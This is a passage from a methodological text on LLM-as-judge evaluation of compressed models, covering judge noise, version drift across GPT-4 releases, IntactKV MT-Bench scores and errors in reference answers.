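Kaplan had Claude Sonnet 5 grade 20% of Qwen's answers twice. The two ratings were identical in 86% of cases and never more than one point apart. Pairwise verdicts may be less stable. Kaplan cites Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which repeated each pairwise judgment fifty times and found that the preferred answer changed in 13.6% of trials on average. If every pair had this chance of a verdict that differed from its usual one, taking the majority of three verdicts would reduce the chance to about 5%. The real improvement is probably smaller, because the changes are likely to cluster in close pairs, where the verdict stays nearly random however often the judge repeats it.

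Measuring noise by repeating judgments requires switching off caching. Otherwise the software may return a stored reply, making the judge seem perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues switched caching off and found that, even at temperature 0, their judges' test–retest reliability averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench.

Kaplan also had two other models grade some of Qwen's answers. Claude Opus 5 rated 176 of them, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88 with Claude Sonnet 5's but were 0.36 points lower on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 226, with a correlation of 0.80 and almost the same average as Claude Sonnet 5. Because Gemini comes from a different developer than the two Claude models, its agreement is better evidence that the results do not depend on one company's models. For single versions of Qwen, Gemini's average differed from Claude Sonnet 5's by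 up to 0.2 points, though each of these comparisons uses only about 30 answers.

The same judge has to grade both the dense model and its compressed copies. If Claude Sonnet 5 had graded the dense model and Claude Opus 5 the compressed one, the 0.36-point gap between the two judges would have made an undamaged copy seem to lose more than Kaplan's bound of 0.3.

### When the judge changes

Usami and colleagues define a judge as a combination of the model version, the chat template, the rubric, the sampling settings, the program that extracts the verdict and the software that runs the model. Changing any of these creates a new judge, which needs new tests. By this definition, studies that used "GPT-4" have used many different judges. Dutta and colleagues used the March 2023 version, Li and colleagues used the June 2023 version, and Marchisio and colleagues used a November 2023 version of GPT-4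 Turbo.

The version of GPT-4 used as the judge can change scores far more than compression does. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the November 2023 version scored the same dialogues more than four points higher than the June version when both wrote the score first. Dutta and colleagues' MT-Bench score for Llama-2-70B-chat differs from Li and colleagues' score by 1.3 points, and a change of version may also explain part of that gap.

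Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem when testing *IntactKV*, a method that improves quantised models by keeping the cached results for the first few tokens of a prompt at full precision. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave different scores to the same answers even at temperature 0. The answers also varied, because the benchmark uses a temperature of 0.7 for writing and roleplay. The researchers therefore had each model answer the questions three times with different random seeds and averaged the scores. They also switched to the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which they found more stable and much cheaper.

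GPT-4 Turbo gave the 16-bit Vicuna-v1.5-7B 5.31 points. The original GPT-4 had given an earlier Vicuna-7B 6.00 in Zheng and colleagues' study, so the new judge was probably stricter. These are the averages for the 13B model, which scored 5.52 at 16 bits:

| Method | 3-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 5.13 | 5.47 |
| OmniQuant | 5.05 | 5.48 |
| AWQ | 5.17 | 5.28 |
| AWQ with IntactKV | 5.34 | 5.35 |
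| AWQ with IntactKV, after further training | 5.44 | 5.50 |

Liu and colleagues write that the trained version of IntactKV matches the 16-bit model at 4 bits while all other methods clearly lag behind. But at 13B, round-to-nearest and OmniQuant are only 0.03 and 0.02 points below it, far too little to rank them after three runs on 80 questions. The 3-bit results are more persuasive, though IntactKV without training lowered the 3-bit 7B model's score from 4.74 to 4.68.

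A dated version name makes a judge easier to identify, but it helps others repeat the work only while OpenAI still offers that version. Once OpenAI withdraws it, published scores remain valid for comparing the models within one study, but researchers outside the company cannot score a new compression method with the same judge and add it to the old table. Norman and colleagues also warn that companies sometimes change a hosted model without announcing it. They ran all their tests within five weeks and describe the results as a snapshot of that period.

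Researchers can limit the damage by publishing the models' answers along with the scores. Others can then use a newer judge to grade the old and new answers together. If the old judge is still available, grading the same sample with both judges shows how much their scores differ, though the average difference may not hold for badly damaged answers. A judge with downloadable weights avoids the risk of withdrawal, provided researchers also keep the prompt, settings and software.

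### Wrong reference answers

Adding questions to a study reduces noise but doesn't correct errors in the reference answers. In the reference-guided tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote the reference solutions, so any mistakes in them passed into the judge prompt. Suppose the solution to the problem about Benjamin's books gave the total as $295 instead of $280. A judge that relied on it would mark a dense model's answer of $280 wrong. If compression then changed the answer to $115, the judge would mark that wrong too and record no loss. If compression changed the answer to $295, the judge would record an improvement.

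Faulty reference solutions mainly hide losses if wrong answers rarely match them. If 10% of the solutions are wrong, the measured loss on questions with reference solutions will be about 10% too small. In MT-Bench's mathematics category, a single faulty solution affects a tenth of the questions. A null comparison does not expose the problem, because both samples from the dense model are graded against the same faulty solution. Grading the answers again repeats the error.

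It is safer to calculate the solutions independently and publish them, as Kaplan did for the hard problems. All 27 mathematical solutions on that list are correct. An older set can be checked quickly by looking at the questions where the dense model gives the same answer in every sample and is marked wrong each time. Either the model repeats a mistake or the solution is wrong, and a person can usually find out which in a few minutes.
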